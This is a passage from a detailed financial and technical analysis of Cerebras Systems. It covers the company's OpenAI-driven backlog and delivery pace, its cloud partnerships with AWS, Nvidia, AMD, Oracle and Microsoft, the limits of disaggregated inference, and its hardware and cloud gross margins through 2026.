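Remaining performance obligations, often called backlog, are revenue that a company has under signed contracts but has not yet recognized. Cerebras's backlog was $24.6 billion at the end of 2025, a total also given by the website Claw Times, which relayed CNBC's report on the April filing. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras reported a backlog of $25.4 billion.

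The prospectus includes a timetable for the $24.6 billion. The dollar amounts below follow from its percentages.

| Period | Share of backlog | Amount |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2026 and 2027 | 15% | $3.7 billion |
| 2028 and 2029 | 43% | $10.6 billion |
| 2030 and later | 42% | $10.3 billion |

Cerebras expects to recognize 85% of the revenue after 2027. It discounts its own lease payments at an average of 8.6% a year. At that rate, the $24.6 billion would have been worth about $18 billion at the end of 2025, assuming the last portion arrives around mid-2031 on average.

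The backlog includes OpenAI's reimbursements of data center costs for the first 250 megawatts, which add little to Cerebras's profit. It excludes reimbursements for the other 500 megawatts, which Cerebras considers too uncertain to estimate, so reported revenue from the contract should exceed the amount now in the backlog if Cerebras delivers everything. The backlog also excludes contracts of a year or less, and presumably the optional 1.25 gigawatts, which OpenAI hasn't committed to buying.

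The backlog changes from one date to the next as follows:

closing backlog = opening backlog + new contracts and revisions − revenue recognized from the backlog

Cerebras's backlog grew by $0.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The company reported $373.5 million of revenue in those six months, and anywhere from none to all of it could have come from the opening backlog. New contracts and revisions must therefore have added between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion. That is large relative to Cerebras's revenue but at most about 5% of the backlog, which still consists mainly of the OpenAI contract.

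### What Cerebras has delivered

Cerebras began delivering capacity to OpenAI in January 2026, and its revenue roughly indicates how much was in service by the third quarter. Core cloud revenue, excluding reimbursed costs, was $144.9 million. 24/7 Wall St. reports that warrants reduced revenue by $36.4 million that quarter, which implies reimbursed costs of about $16 million. Cerebras's cloud business therefore billed about $161 million, including these costs.

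At $6.7 million per megawatt-year, the lowest price above before accounting for the warrant, one megawatt brings in about $1.67 million a quarter. If the entire $161 million had come from OpenAI, it would have paid for 97 megawatts. OpenAI's actual capacity was probably well below that, since the cloud line also includes other customers and support. Cerebras therefore had on average less than 13% of the committed capacity in service during the quarter, unless it charges much less for the early tranches or OpenAI has taken some of the computing as hardware.

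Deliveries seem to be growing. In Sina Finance's *Cerebras Systems首席执行官：OpenAI业务* (2026), a one-line news bulletin, Feldman says business with OpenAI grew from the second quarter to the third and should grow further. The reimbursed costs, most or all of which probably come from the OpenAI contract, are consistent with this. They more than tripled from the first quarter to the second and rose slightly in the third. But such costs can include one-time building work, so they are an imperfect guide to capacity.

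Cerebras now has to deliver capacity much faster. If it had 97 megawatts in service in the third quarter, it would need to add about 73 megawatts, or three-quarters of that total, in each of the following nine quarters to reach 750 by the end of 2028.

Cerebras has found most of the data center space it needs for OpenAI's order. The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026) reports that Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data center capacity live or under contract, for delivery by the end of 2027. That would be less than OpenAI's order even if OpenAI got all of it, but Cerebras has another year to find the rest. In its summary of the first-quarter earnings call, MarketBeat (2026) says Cerebras was renting third-party capacity to meet demand while it built its own data centers.

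The backlog timetable also depends heavily on 2027. Cerebras expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026. Even if all of that came out of the backlog, Cerebras would need about $2.7 billion more in 2027 to reach the $3.7 billion in the timetable. It plans to "more than triple revenue in 2027", which would be enough, since three times 2026's core revenue is more than $2.8 billion. But earning $2.7 billion from OpenAI alone would require an average of 300 to 400 megawatts in service over the year. Other customers and reimbursed costs will supply some of the revenue, so the capacity needed is somewhat lower, but it is still several times what Cerebras was running for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

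### Whether the backlog is secure

The backlog is much firmer than a sales forecast because OpenAI is legally required to buy the 750 megawatts. OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1.0 billion and will earn more shares as deliveries proceed, so it would lose something by abandoning the contract.

However, nearly all of this revenue depends on capacity that Cerebras had not built when it signed the contract. Its total revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $584 million, only 2.4% of the backlog at the start of the year. A shortage of chips, power or finished buildings could delay the remaining capacity, and a long enough delay would give OpenAI the right to cancel. Cerebras also says the timing may change at the customer's request, so OpenAI may be able to slow the schedule without canceling.

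OpenAI also has to be able to pay. Cerebras lists OpenAI's "ability or willingness to perform" among its risks, and investors have worried about it too. In *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*, Prior (2026) wrote in December that this one customer relationship was moving Cerebras's shares more than any major technology partnership announced that month. Investors' worry isn't evidence that OpenAI will miss a payment, but most of the payments are due after 2027, and the take-or-pay clause protects Cerebras only to the extent that OpenAI can pay then.

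Delay seems more likely than cancellation. Cancellation would hurt both companies, whereas they could agree on new dates whenever a building was late or OpenAI wanted to spend less in a particular year. Cerebras might then keep the full $25.4 billion in its backlog while the revenue arrived years later than planned. The backlog total would give investors little warning of this, so they would learn more from the share that Cerebras expects to recognize as revenue within two years and from the number of megawatts in service.

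## Amazon Web Services and selling through other companies' clouds

Cerebras and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a partnership on March 13, 2026, under which Cerebras's machines will run in AWS's data centers. AWS will supply the buildings and the power, which Cerebras has to find under its OpenAI contract. AWS will sell the computing through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which its customers pay to use AI models from many developers. StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026), an edited copy of Cerebras's announcement, says the models will include leading open-source ones and Amazon's Nova family.

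Cerebras was already selling its service through storefronts such as AWS Marketplace, and the May amendment also lists IBM's watsonx Model Gateway and Vercel AI Gateway. Requests through these services presumably still run on machines that Cerebras hosts, so they use as much of its data center space as requests from direct customers, while requests on Bedrock will use none.

### The term sheet

Cerebras says its term sheet with AWS is binding and that AWS will be the first hyperscaler, or operator of a very large general-purpose cloud, to put Cerebras systems in its own data centers. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the full contract is written, and many are not binding. The binding parts of this one cover pricing, exclusivity, minimum capacity and a first multi-year lease. The companies still had to negotiate definitive agreements, which normally settle matters such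 as service levels, liability for delays and rights to terminate.

In March, Amazon (2026) described the system combining its chips with Cerebras's as "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock". Cerebras has since agreed to build similar systems with AMD and Nvidia and to put machines in Oracle's cloud, so the restriction may cover only the version that uses Amazon's chips, though it could also have been broader and expired.

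Cerebras gave Amazon a warrant to buy about 2.7 million shares at $100 each. Reports that Amazon was buying about $270 million of Cerebras stock probably refer to this warrant, since the shares would cost about that much in total. If so, Amazon would pay the full $270 million only if it exercised the whole warrant, and it may not have paid anything yet.

Unlike OpenAI, which pays almost nothing for its warrant shares, Amazon gains only if the shares trade above $100. Its warrant would have been worth about $230 million if exercised at the offer price of $185, but nothing if exercised at the end of November. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) gives a price of $126.11 on the morning of December 1, after a rise of 26.67%, which puts the previous close at about $99.60. The warrant could still become valuable, but it is a much smaller incentive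 than OpenAI's.

It is unclear whether the companies have signed the definitive agreements. According to *Cerebras电话会* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the August earnings call, Cerebras's managers said the $25.4 billion backlog included nothing from AWS or any other hyperscaler. A signed contract with a minimum purchase would normally add to the backlog, so this suggests that Cerebras didn't have one yet. But US accounting rules treat lease income separately from the contracts counted in backlog. If Amazon is leasing the machines from Cerebras, even a signed lease might not be included in the backlog.

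### How two machines share one answer

Cerebras and Amazon plan to split each request between two kinds of chip, an approach called disaggregated inference. Amazon's Trainium chips will process the prompt (prefill), and Cerebras's wafers will generate the answer (decode).

As Trainium reads the prompt, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. The model uses them to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The machine stores them in a key-value (KV) cache so it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each new token of the answer. Conventional AI chips such as Trainium handle this prompt-reading stage well.

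According to Cerebras, Trainium then sends the cache to the wafers over EFA, Amazon's high-speed network. The wafers load the cache and begin generating text, adding each new token's keys and values to it. Both machines run the model, so each needs its own copy of the weights.

Cerebras's newer design with Nvidia works the same way. *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Cerebras component called KVPortal, which runs on the Nvidia GPUs and sends the cache to the wafers over Ethernet. KVPortal uses RDMA, a technique in which one machine writes directly into another's memory. Nvidia's Dynamo software chooses the machines for each request, based partly on where useful caches already exist.

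An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may use this connection repeatedly. If it opens a long file halfway through a task, the model has to process the file before it can continue, which requires more prefill and another transfer.

### What limits the gain

The split lets the same wafers serve more users. It doesn't speed up the writing of any one answer, since the wafers generate tokens as they did before. The gain depends on how much of their time the wafers used to spend reading prompts. If they write at the same rate as before, then:

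largest possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 − share of wafer time previously spent on prefill)

Wafers that spent half their time on prefill could at most double their output by moving that work to other chips. A fivefold increase would require prefill to have taken 80% of their time. That is conceivable for coding agents, which may read a lot of code to change a few lines, but much less likely for a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions. Wafers that only decode might also do so more efficiently, for example by handling larger batches, which would raise the limit somewhat.

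The prefill machines also take up space and power. If they replaced half the wafers at a site that had held only wafers, total output would rise fivefold only if the wafers had been spending 90% of their time on prefill.

The network adds a delay before the answer starts. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) notes that the design puts the network on the critical path, meaning that the answer can't begin until the cache has arrived. The amount of data is:

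cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values, and the heads are parallel parts of each layer. Cerebras advertised the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 at 1,600 tokens per second. That version is built on Meta's Llama and has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, its cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token. The figures in the table are for a connection that carries 50 gigabytes per second.

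| Prompt length | Cache size | Transfer time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.33 GB | 0.007 seconds |
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | 0.07 seconds |
| 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 0.66 seconds |

A user would hardly notice the delay for a short prompt. For a 100,000-token prompt, the transfer takes as long as generating about 1,050 tokens at the advertised speed, so it could cancel out much of the benefit if the answer is short. The operator can hide part of the delay by sending each layer's cache while the prefill machine works on the next layer, and the wafers can serve other users in the meantime.

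Memory on the wafers is probably a harder limit. Four wafers have 176 gigabytes, and this model's weights take up 140, leaving 36. The cache for one conversation of 100,000 tokens would nearly fill that space, as would the caches for about ten conversations of 10,000 tokens. Moving the prefill to another machine doesn't help, because the wafers still need the whole cache to generate the answer. To fit more, the operator has to add wafers, store the cache in fewer bytes or use a model with a smaller cache.

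Traffic also has to suit the mix of machines. If an operator buys enough Trainium chips for prompts of 10,000 tokens and customers start sending 50,000, the wafers will sit idle until the Trainium chips finish. If prompts get shorter, the Trainium chips will sit idle instead. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*, the split is best for large, stable workloads. Most customers have mixed workloads, and running both stages on the same machine is still ideal for those. AWS and Cerebras plan to support both arrangements, so much of what Amazon sells may not benefit from the split.

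Nvidia's design reduces this problem for the GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) says operators can move them between prefill and other work as demand changes. The wafers have fewer other uses, although they can also do prefill when there is too little decoding to keep them busy.

### The claim of five times the throughput

On the August call, Cerebras said that pairing its machines with AMD's Helios racks could raise throughput fivefold without reducing speed. Helios combines AMD's Instinct GPUs and general-purpose processors. Cerebras expected to deploy the combination in the fourth quarter of 2026. 杨 quotes Feldman as saying that each system would bring in more revenue, which is true if customers want the extra tokens. The operator would also have to pay for the Helios racks, so its profit would grow proportionally less than its token output.

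Cerebras gave no model, prompt length or baseline for the figure in 杨's account. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether the wafers had been spending 80% of their time on prefill or whether Cerebras was comparing the new system with something else.

The fivefold figure also predates the AMD claim. In March, the announcement edited by StorageNewsletter promised "5x more high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint" from pairing wafers with Trainium. In August, according to a copy of the second-quarter results published by StorageNewsletter (2026), Cerebras expected to bring "the same 5x throughput benefits" to Bedrock. Helios and Trainium are different machines, and two careful measurements would be unlikely to give the same multiple. The figure looks more like an estimate of what the wafers could do once they no longer had to process prompts. Harris (2026), in *AMD Expands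 Microsoft Foothold With New Azure AI Deal*, reported in July that AMD would start shipping Helios to customers in the second half of 2026, so Cerebras can't have had much experience with it in commercial use by the August call.

There doesn't appear to be an independent measurement of either combination. A useful test would run one large model on prompts of several lengths and compare total output for the same money and electricity, with each user's speed held constant. Cerebras's design could do well on that test without reaching a fivefold gain, and even a doubling would be valuable because the company's output depends on scarce wafers and data center space.

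In the partnership announced on December 1, Nvidia promises "greater throughput per megawatt" from its GB300 racks and Cerebras's CS-3s. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that the companies gave no benchmarks or power figures and named no customers.

### Where the partnerships stand

In March, Amazon said the service would launch on Bedrock "in the next couple of months". Cerebras now expects it in the first quarter of 2027, more than half a year later than Amazon's statement implied. The delay means that when Cerebras went public, and for the rest of 2026, Amazon's customers could not use the part of the partnership that investors had heard most about.

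The Nvidia version may reach customers first. The companies say that it will be available in Cerebras's own cloud before the end of 2026 and that installation in customers' data centers has begun. Their plans for 2027 include Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5. They haven't disclosed financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026).

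Oracle announced in October that it would run Cerebras machines in its data centers and offer services on them from 2027. It didn't say how many it would use, according to Dina's *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (2026). ServerNews' *В Oracle Cloud Infrastructure появятся ускорители Cerebras* (2026) says the partnership will use Oracle's Dedicated AI Clusters, part of its service for large businesses. Oracle may therefore sell much of the computing as reserved capacity, which would compete with one of the main products of Cerebras's own cloud.

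Cerebras disclosed a deal with Microsoft when it reported its third-quarter results on November 12. According to Wheatley, Feldman said the companies had signed it about a month earlier and that revenue should begin in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Feldman promised further details in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026). The companies have not disclosed the deal's price, length or quantity. It is also unclear whether Microsoft will put the machines in its own buildings and resell the service, as Amazon plans to do, or use computing that Cerebras hosts.

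Cerebras's backlog is poor evidence of whether its deals with cloud companies are small. Wheatley writes that the backlog's small rise, from about $25 billion to $26 billion, does little to settle concerns that they are. But ServerNews reports that the September 30 total of $26.1 billion excluded both Oracle and Microsoft, as one would expect if Cerebras signed with Microsoft in October and announced Oracle late that month. The figure for the end of December will be more informative, unless the deals are leases.

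Harris reported in July that Microsoft is also installing AMD's Helios racks in its cloud to run advanced AI models. Microsoft will therefore own machines that could do the prefill for Cerebras's wafers, whether or not the new deal requires it.

### Wider reach and weaker control

Amazon can offer Cerebras's speed to companies that would not have sought it out. Many already keep their data in AWS, have approved it as a supplier and have committed to spending a certain amount there. They can try a faster model on Bedrock without having their security and purchasing departments review a new supplier. Cerebras would need a large sales force and several years to build a comparable business alone.

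Amazon also takes on some of the risk that Cerebras assumed when it became a host. If Amazon leased machines for, say, $10 million a year, Cerebras would receive that amount whether Amazon sold $15 million of tokens on them or only $6 million. If sales were low, Cerebras would not have an empty building to pay for. The minimum capacity in the term sheet suggests that at least part of the arrangement works like this, though the lease could also include payments that vary with use.

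In return for this protection, Amazon keeps the extra revenue when demand is strong. It also decides what to charge on Bedrock, which models to offer and how prominently to present the fast version. If customers are willing to pay much more for quick answers, Amazon will learn that before Cerebras does and can use it when the lease comes up for renewal.

Amazon's own chips strengthen its position. In the split system, everyone who uses Cerebras for decoding also uses Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon could later design a chip that decodes fast enough for most purposes, connect it to the same network and stop renewing its leases for Cerebras's wafers. Its customers buy access to a model on Bedrock and might not know or care that the chip had changed. AMD and Nvidia could do the same with their own racks, and Microsoft also designs AI chips.

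Cerebras has some protection because it went from one announced supplier of prefill machines to three within nine months, and because customers that already own AMD or Nvidia GPUs can keep them and add wafers. According to 杨, Cerebras's managers said on the August call that this opened up the large existing stock of GPUs as a market. Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, describes Cerebras and Nvidia as companies that "once pitched rival answers to AI computing". Barron's, quoted by Inquisitr, wrote that the deal had turned Cerebras's biggest threat into an ally. That seems too strong, because Nvidia still sells GPUs that do both prefill and decoding, and it will gain from the partnership only as long as wafers remain clearly better at decoding than anything it can make itself.

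For now, the benefits of using other companies' buildings probably outweigh these drawbacks, because a shortage of data center space is already holding back Cerebras's own cloud. ServerNews reports that Cerebras expects fourth-quarter cloud revenue to stay near the third quarter's $145 million because of the shortage. To reach its forecast of $310 million to $330 million in total core revenue, Cerebras would need $165 million to $185 million from hardware, about twice as much as in the third quarter.

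On that forecast, cloud revenue would fall to about 45% of core revenue in the fourth quarter and be around 52% for the full year, well below the 58% implied by the third-quarter mix. The extra hardware may not all go to cloud companies, but any machines that Oracle or Microsoft buys outright for its cloud will count as hardware revenue.

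## Gross margin: why the cloud earned less than the hardware

In 2025 Cerebras kept about 43 cents of each dollar of hardware revenue after direct costs, and 30 cents of each dollar of cloud revenue. A year earlier it kept more from the cloud, at 61 cents compared with 35 cents from hardware.

These shares are gross margins:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

For hardware, the cost of revenue is mainly wafers, other parts, assembly, shipping and warranty work. For cloud and other services, it is mainly data centers, staff, and the depreciation or rental of equipment. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years Cerebras uses it. Gross margin excludes the costs of research, marketing and administration.

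The table follows from the annual accounts that Cerebras included in its May amendment, in millions of dollars.

| | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hardware, 2024 | 212.0 | 137.3 | 74.7 | 35.2% |
| Hardware, 2025 | 358.4 | 204.7 | 153.7 | 42.9% |
| Cloud and other services, 2024 | 78.3 | 30.2 | 48.1 | 61.4% |
| Cloud and other services, 2025 | 151.6 | 106.2 | 45.4 | 29.9% |
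| Total, 2024 | 290.3 | 167.5 | 122.7 | 42.3% |
| Total, 2025 | 510.0 | 310.9 | 199.1 | 39.0% |

Cloud revenue almost doubled from 2024, rising by $73.3 million, but cloud costs rose by $76.0 million, so the cloud's gross profit fell by $2.7 million. The company's total margin fell by only 3.3 points because the hardware margin rose so much. If the hardware margin had stayed at 35.2%, the total margin would have been about 34%.

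Cerebras blames the fall in gross margin mainly on higher data center costs for its inference cloud. That is surely right, but it doesn't explain whether the problem was temporary. Cerebras may have been paying for buildings and machines before it had the customers to use them, in which case the margin should recover as traffic arrives. Or hosting may be less profitable than selling machines, because a host keeps paying for rent, power and staff and has to compete on price with everyone else who sells tokens.

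### When the costs arrived

The quarterly figures for the cloud line, again in millions of dollars, help separate these explanations. The figures for the first half of each year come from Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026), the filing with its second-quarter results.

| Quarter | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 2025 | 29.8 | 9.5 | 68.2% |
| Q2 2025 | 33.0 | 24.6 | 25.6% |
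| Q3 2025 | 38.9 | 32.6 | 16.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 49.8 | 39.5 | 20.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 82.8 | 42.3 | 48.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 126.0 | 101.4 | 19.5% |

Between the first and second quarters of 2025, the cloud line's costs rose by $15.1 million and its revenue by $3.2 million. Cerebras had announced six new data centers that March. Most of a host's costs, such as rent and depreciation, don't depend on traffic.

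The first quarter of 2026 is the best evidence that the costs came before the revenue. Revenue rose by $33.0 million from the previous quarter, while costs rose by only $2.8 million. That increase was due to $4.0 million of data center costs that a customer reimbursed. Excluding reimbursements, revenue rose by 58% and costs fell slightly. Cerebras can't have added that much computing without raising its costs, so it had probably been paying for most of the machines before OpenAI began using them in January.

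In the second quarter of 2026, the line's costs more than doubled, and its margin fell back to its level at the end of 2025. Part of the drop came from the accounting for warrants and stock pay, and part came from a shortage of machines in the right places.

The hardware margin isn't a very steady benchmark either. The 42.9% for 2025 combines an ordinary first half, at 32.1%, with an unusually good second half, at 49.8% (calculated by subtracting the first half's figures from the full year's). Cerebras doesn't explain the jump. It may have spread its fixed costs over more machines, or got a better price from MBZUAI, its main hardware buyer that year.

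### Warrants, reimbursements and capacity in a hurry

In the May amendment, Cerebras warned investors that its gross margin would be "significantly lower" in the near term and gave three main reasons.

The deduction for customers' warrants, which accountants call contra-revenue, is one factor that lowers the reported gross margin. If a customer pays $100 for a machine that cost $60 to make, the gross profit is $40 and the margin is 40%. If Cerebras also has to deduct $20 for the customer's warrant, it reports revenue of $80, a gross profit of $20 and a margin of 25%, although the cash the customer pays and the cost of the machine haven't changed.

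These deductions will continue for years. On June 30, 2026, Cerebras had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet that it had yet to deduct from revenue, up from $152 million six months earlier. It classed $168 million of this as current, meaning it expected to deduct that amount over the following year, or about $42 million a quarter. The total may grow as customers earn more shares. The $1.13 billion may include Amazon's warrant, since MarketBeat describes a newly signed definitive agreement with AWS in its summary of the June earnings call.

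Pass-through costs lower the margin without lowering the profit. Suppose Cerebras earns $100 from computing that costs it $60. It also pays $50 for a customer's share of a building, and the customer reimburses it $51. Its revenue is then $151 and its costs are $110, so gross profit has risen from $40 to $41, but the margin has fallen from 40% to 27%. The actual markup is about as small. In the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras collected $14.5 million in reimbursements against costs of $14.1 million.

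The third pressure, which Cerebras calls "start-up costs related to expediting the availability of cloud capacity", affects profit as well as margin. For example, a data center might cost $10 million a quarter from the day it opens, with no revenue in its first quarter and $20 million in each later one. Once busy, it would have a margin of 50%. A company with one busy site and one new one would have revenue of $20 million and costs of $20 million, so its margin would be zero. With ten busy sites and one new one, its margin would be 45%.

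A host that keeps growing quickly will therefore keep reporting a lower margin than its mature sites earn. By 2028, Cerebras has to multiply its capacity for OpenAI, so it may have these costs for several years, even if every site eventually does well.

### Renting back its own machines

To add capacity faster, Cerebras also rented machines it had already supplied to a customer. The amendment lists equipment rental among the cloud line's costs, but its discussion of margins doesn't mention such a deal. According to Quartz (2026), the chief financial officer, Bob Komin, said on the June earnings call, six weeks after the listing, that Cerebras was temporarily leasing back data center capacity it had deployed with an existing client. Komin expected this to lower the cloud line's core margin by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026.

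The client is probably G42 or MBZUAI, which together accounted for 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025 and own large clusters of its machines. Cerebras had already sold computing on G42's Condor Galaxy machines in 2024.

Suppose Cerebras spends $1.8 million to make a machine and can sell its computing for $2 million a year. If it keeps the machine for four years, depreciation is $0.45 million a year. Space, power and staff add $0.55 million, so the annual cost is $1 million and the margin is 50%. If Cerebras instead sold the machine to a customer for $3 million and later rented it back, with its space and power, for $1.5 million a year, the margin on the same computing would be 25%.

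Cerebras hasn't necessarily done badly in the second case, because it made $1.2 million when it sold the machine. That profit went into the hardware line, probably in an earlier year, while the high rent goes into the cloud line now. Some of the gap between the two lines in 2026 therefore comes from Cerebras renting back machines it sold at a profit.

*Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) quotes Feldman as saying that "buildings are the limiting factor". If so, the leaseback let Cerebras get machines that were already installed in a building, and the company should need the leaseback less once its own sites open.

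### Margins in 2026

Cerebras also publishes core margins, which treat warrants and reimbursements the same way core revenue does and exclude employees' stock-based pay. The first-quarter core figures by line below are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| Gross margin | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported, total | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Reported, hardware | 41.3% | 1.8% |
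| Reported, cloud and other services | 48.9% | 19.5% |
| Core, total | 46.5% | 40.6% |
| Core, hardware | 42.0% | 38.8% |
| Core, cloud and other services | 52.9% | 41.8% |

The cloud line earned a higher margin than hardware in both quarters and on both measures, the reverse of 2025. GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* gives reported first-quarter margins of 41% for hardware and 49% for cloud.

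The reported total margin then fell by 30 points in one quarter. Most of that drop is the gap between the reported and core margins, which was 26 points in the second quarter. The core margin was 40.6%. Warrant deductions lowered it by about 16 points, reimbursed costs by less than 2, and employees' stock pay and the related payroll tax by about 9. Cerebras had warned about the stock pay too. Many employees held share awards that could vest only if the company went public, so when it did, Cerebras had to record several years' worth of stock pay at once.

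Neither measure seems quite right for investors who want to know how profitable the computing is. It makes sense to leave out the reimbursed costs, which have little to do with Cerebras's own business, and the catch-up in stock pay, which won't recur, but to deduct the warrants, which are in effect a discount. On this basis, total gross margin was about 46% in the first quarter, 25% in the second and 36% for the half-year. The half-year figure is the fairest because the warrant deductions jumped from $2.1 million in the first quarter to $44.3 million in the second. Over the half-year, gross margin was about 41% for the cloud line and about 30% for hardware.

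The amendment had also predicted that gross profit would soon fall both in dollars and as a percentage of revenue, and it did. Reported gross profit fell from $86.2 million in the first quarter to $25.6 million in the second. Core gross profit fell from $89.1 million to $85.2 million, although core revenue rose 10%.

The leaseback accounts for a good part of the fall in the core margin. It lowered the company's gross margin by about 5 points in the second quarter, according to the brokerage site Webull's account of the August earnings call. That is about $10.5 million on core revenue of $209.9 million, or 8 points of the cloud line's margin. Without the leaseback, the cloud line's core margin would have been about 50%, not far below the first quarter's 52.9%.

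Even so, Cerebras could no longer add revenue at almost no extra cost, as it had at the start of the year. In the second quarter, core cloud revenue rose by $47.9 million and the matching costs rose by $36.8 million. Excluding the leaseback, each extra dollar of revenue came with about 55 cents of extra cost. Cerebras had apparently used up most of its idle machines and was paying for new ones.

第一财经 says Cerebras's third-quarter gross margin was 20%, far below the 35.7% that analysts expected. The 20% is the reported margin, and analysts were probably forecasting something closer to the core margin, which Cerebras had forecast at 38% to 40%. The same mismatch led to conflicting headlines about that quarter's revenue.

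The core margin for the third quarter can be estimated from the reported margin of 20%, which on $210.8 million of revenue is a gross profit of about $42 million. 24/7 Wall St. puts the warrant deductions at $36.4 million and stock pay at $155.1 million. Cost of revenue included 10% of stock pay in the first quarter and 4% in the second. Adding back the warrant deductions and 4% to 10% of stock pay gives a core gross profit of $84 million to $94 million, or roughly 37% to 41% of core revenue. So the core margin was probably close to the guidance and had changed little since the second quarter.

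The mix within that total seems to have moved in the cloud's favor. 证券时报 reports that the cloud margin rose sharply in the third quarter while the hardware margin came under pressure. If the comparison is with a year earlier, the cloud margin rose from a low base of 16.2%.

### Hosting without the support contracts

The cloud line's gross margin is still an unreliable measure of the margin on hosting, because the line also includes support work, which probably has a much higher margin since it needs staff but no machines or buildings. The line's gross margin was 61.4% in 2024, when the inference cloud was open for only the last few months.

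A rough way to separate hosting is to assume that all the other work stayed as it was in the first quarter of 2025, when the whole line had revenue of $29.8 million and a margin of 68.2%. The remainder in later quarters is then the new hosting business. The figures are in millions of dollars, and those for 2026 use the core measure.

| Period | Hosting revenue | Hosting gross profit | Hosting margin |
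|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q2 to Q4 2025 | 32.2 | −36.0 | −112% |
| Q1 2026 | 49.9 | 21.8 | 44% |
| Q2 2026 | 97.9 | 33.0 | 34% |

On this assumption, Cerebras spent more than two dollars on hosting for each dollar of hosting revenue in the last nine months of 2025. The 29.9% margin for the year therefore combined a loss on hosting with a profit on support. No one could run a cloud at such a loss for long, which is another reason to think that much of the capacity was idle.

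The assumption tends to overstate hosting's margin, because Cerebras tells investors that support revenue grew in 2025. It also counts any hosting from the first quarter of 2025 as support, which tends to understate the margin. If support and similar work were 50% larger in 2026, at the same margin, hosting's gross margin would have been about 33% in the first quarter and 28% in the second, compared with 42.0% and 38.8% for core hardware. Hosting therefore probably had a lower margin than hardware in the second quarter, even though the revenue line that includes hosting had a higher one.

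Under these two assumptions, hosting's gross margin in the second quarter would have been 40% to 44% without the leaseback, about the same as hardware's or slightly higher.

The 2026 results mostly support the view that costs came before revenue. The margin recovered as soon as a large customer arrived, and a temporary rental explains much of the later fall. But the results don't yet show that hosting is a better business than selling machines. At best, hosting seems to earn a similar gross margin, and Cerebras recovers a machine's price over several years instead of at delivery.

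### The target of 60%

In June, Cerebras forecast a core gross margin of 36% to 38% for the second quarter and 38% to 41% for the year. It earned 40.6% in the second quarter, and in August it raised its forecast for the year to between 41% and 43%. The midpoints of the August margin and revenue forecasts imply a margin of about 42% in the fourth quarter. That fits Webull's account, in which managers expected a recovery that quarter as Cerebras's own sites opened.

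The fourth quarter will be a weaker test of this than it looked in August, because Cerebras now expects about half of the quarter's revenue to come from hardware. A few large system sales could produce a good total margin, so the core margin of the cloud line alone will be more informative.

Cerebras is aiming for a gross margin of at least 60% in the longer run. If the cloud reached 80% of core revenue and hardware margins stayed at 40%, the cloud would need a 65% margin to meet that target. Its margin has exceeded 65% only in the first quarter of 2025, when it had little hosting to pay for. In the second quarter of 2026, the cloud's costs were about 50 cents per dollar of revenue, even excluding the leaseback, and they would have to fall to 35 cents to reach a 65% margin.

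Faster machines would help raise the margin, and moving prompts onto other companies' chips might too. But as hosting grows, support contracts will make up a smaller share of the revenue line, which will lower the margin. A 60% margin looks possible but a long way off, and it depends on customers continuing to pay a premium for speed.

### Comparing Cerebras with a GPU cloud

Cloud companies record depreciation in different places, which makes their gross margins hard to compare. Cerebras includes the depreciation of its hosted machines in the cost of revenue. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, records most of its depreciation below gross profit, in a line called technology and infrastructure.

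In 2024, CoreWeave had revenue of about $1.9 billion and a cost of revenue of about $0.5 billion, for a gross margin of 74%. Including its technology and infrastructure expense of just under $1.0 billion lowers the margin to about 24%. Calculated on the same basis as Cerebras's, the margin is a little higher than 24%, because that expense covers some engineering work as well as depreciation.

Cerebras's 29.9% cloud margin in 2025 is therefore much closer to CoreWeave's than the headline figures suggest, though the support contracts help Cerebras. The adjustment can also be made in reverse, by removing depreciation and amortization from the cloud line's costs. Cerebras recorded $42.6 million of these expenses in the first half of 2026. If they all fell within the cloud line's costs, removing them would raise its core margin for the half-year from 46% to about 67%. That is an upper limit, since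 some of the depreciation is on equipment for research and other purposes.

Cerebras should earn a higher gross margin than a GPU cloud whose machines are equally busy. CoreWeave depreciates the price it paid for its GPUs, which includes Nvidia's profit, while Cerebras depreciates only what its machines cost to make. When Cerebras hosts a machine, it can therefore earn both the manufacturer's profit and the host's. Its cloud's low margin in 2025 again suggests that the machines had too few users, though a CS-3 may also be an expensive way to produce tokens.

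### From gross profit to net income

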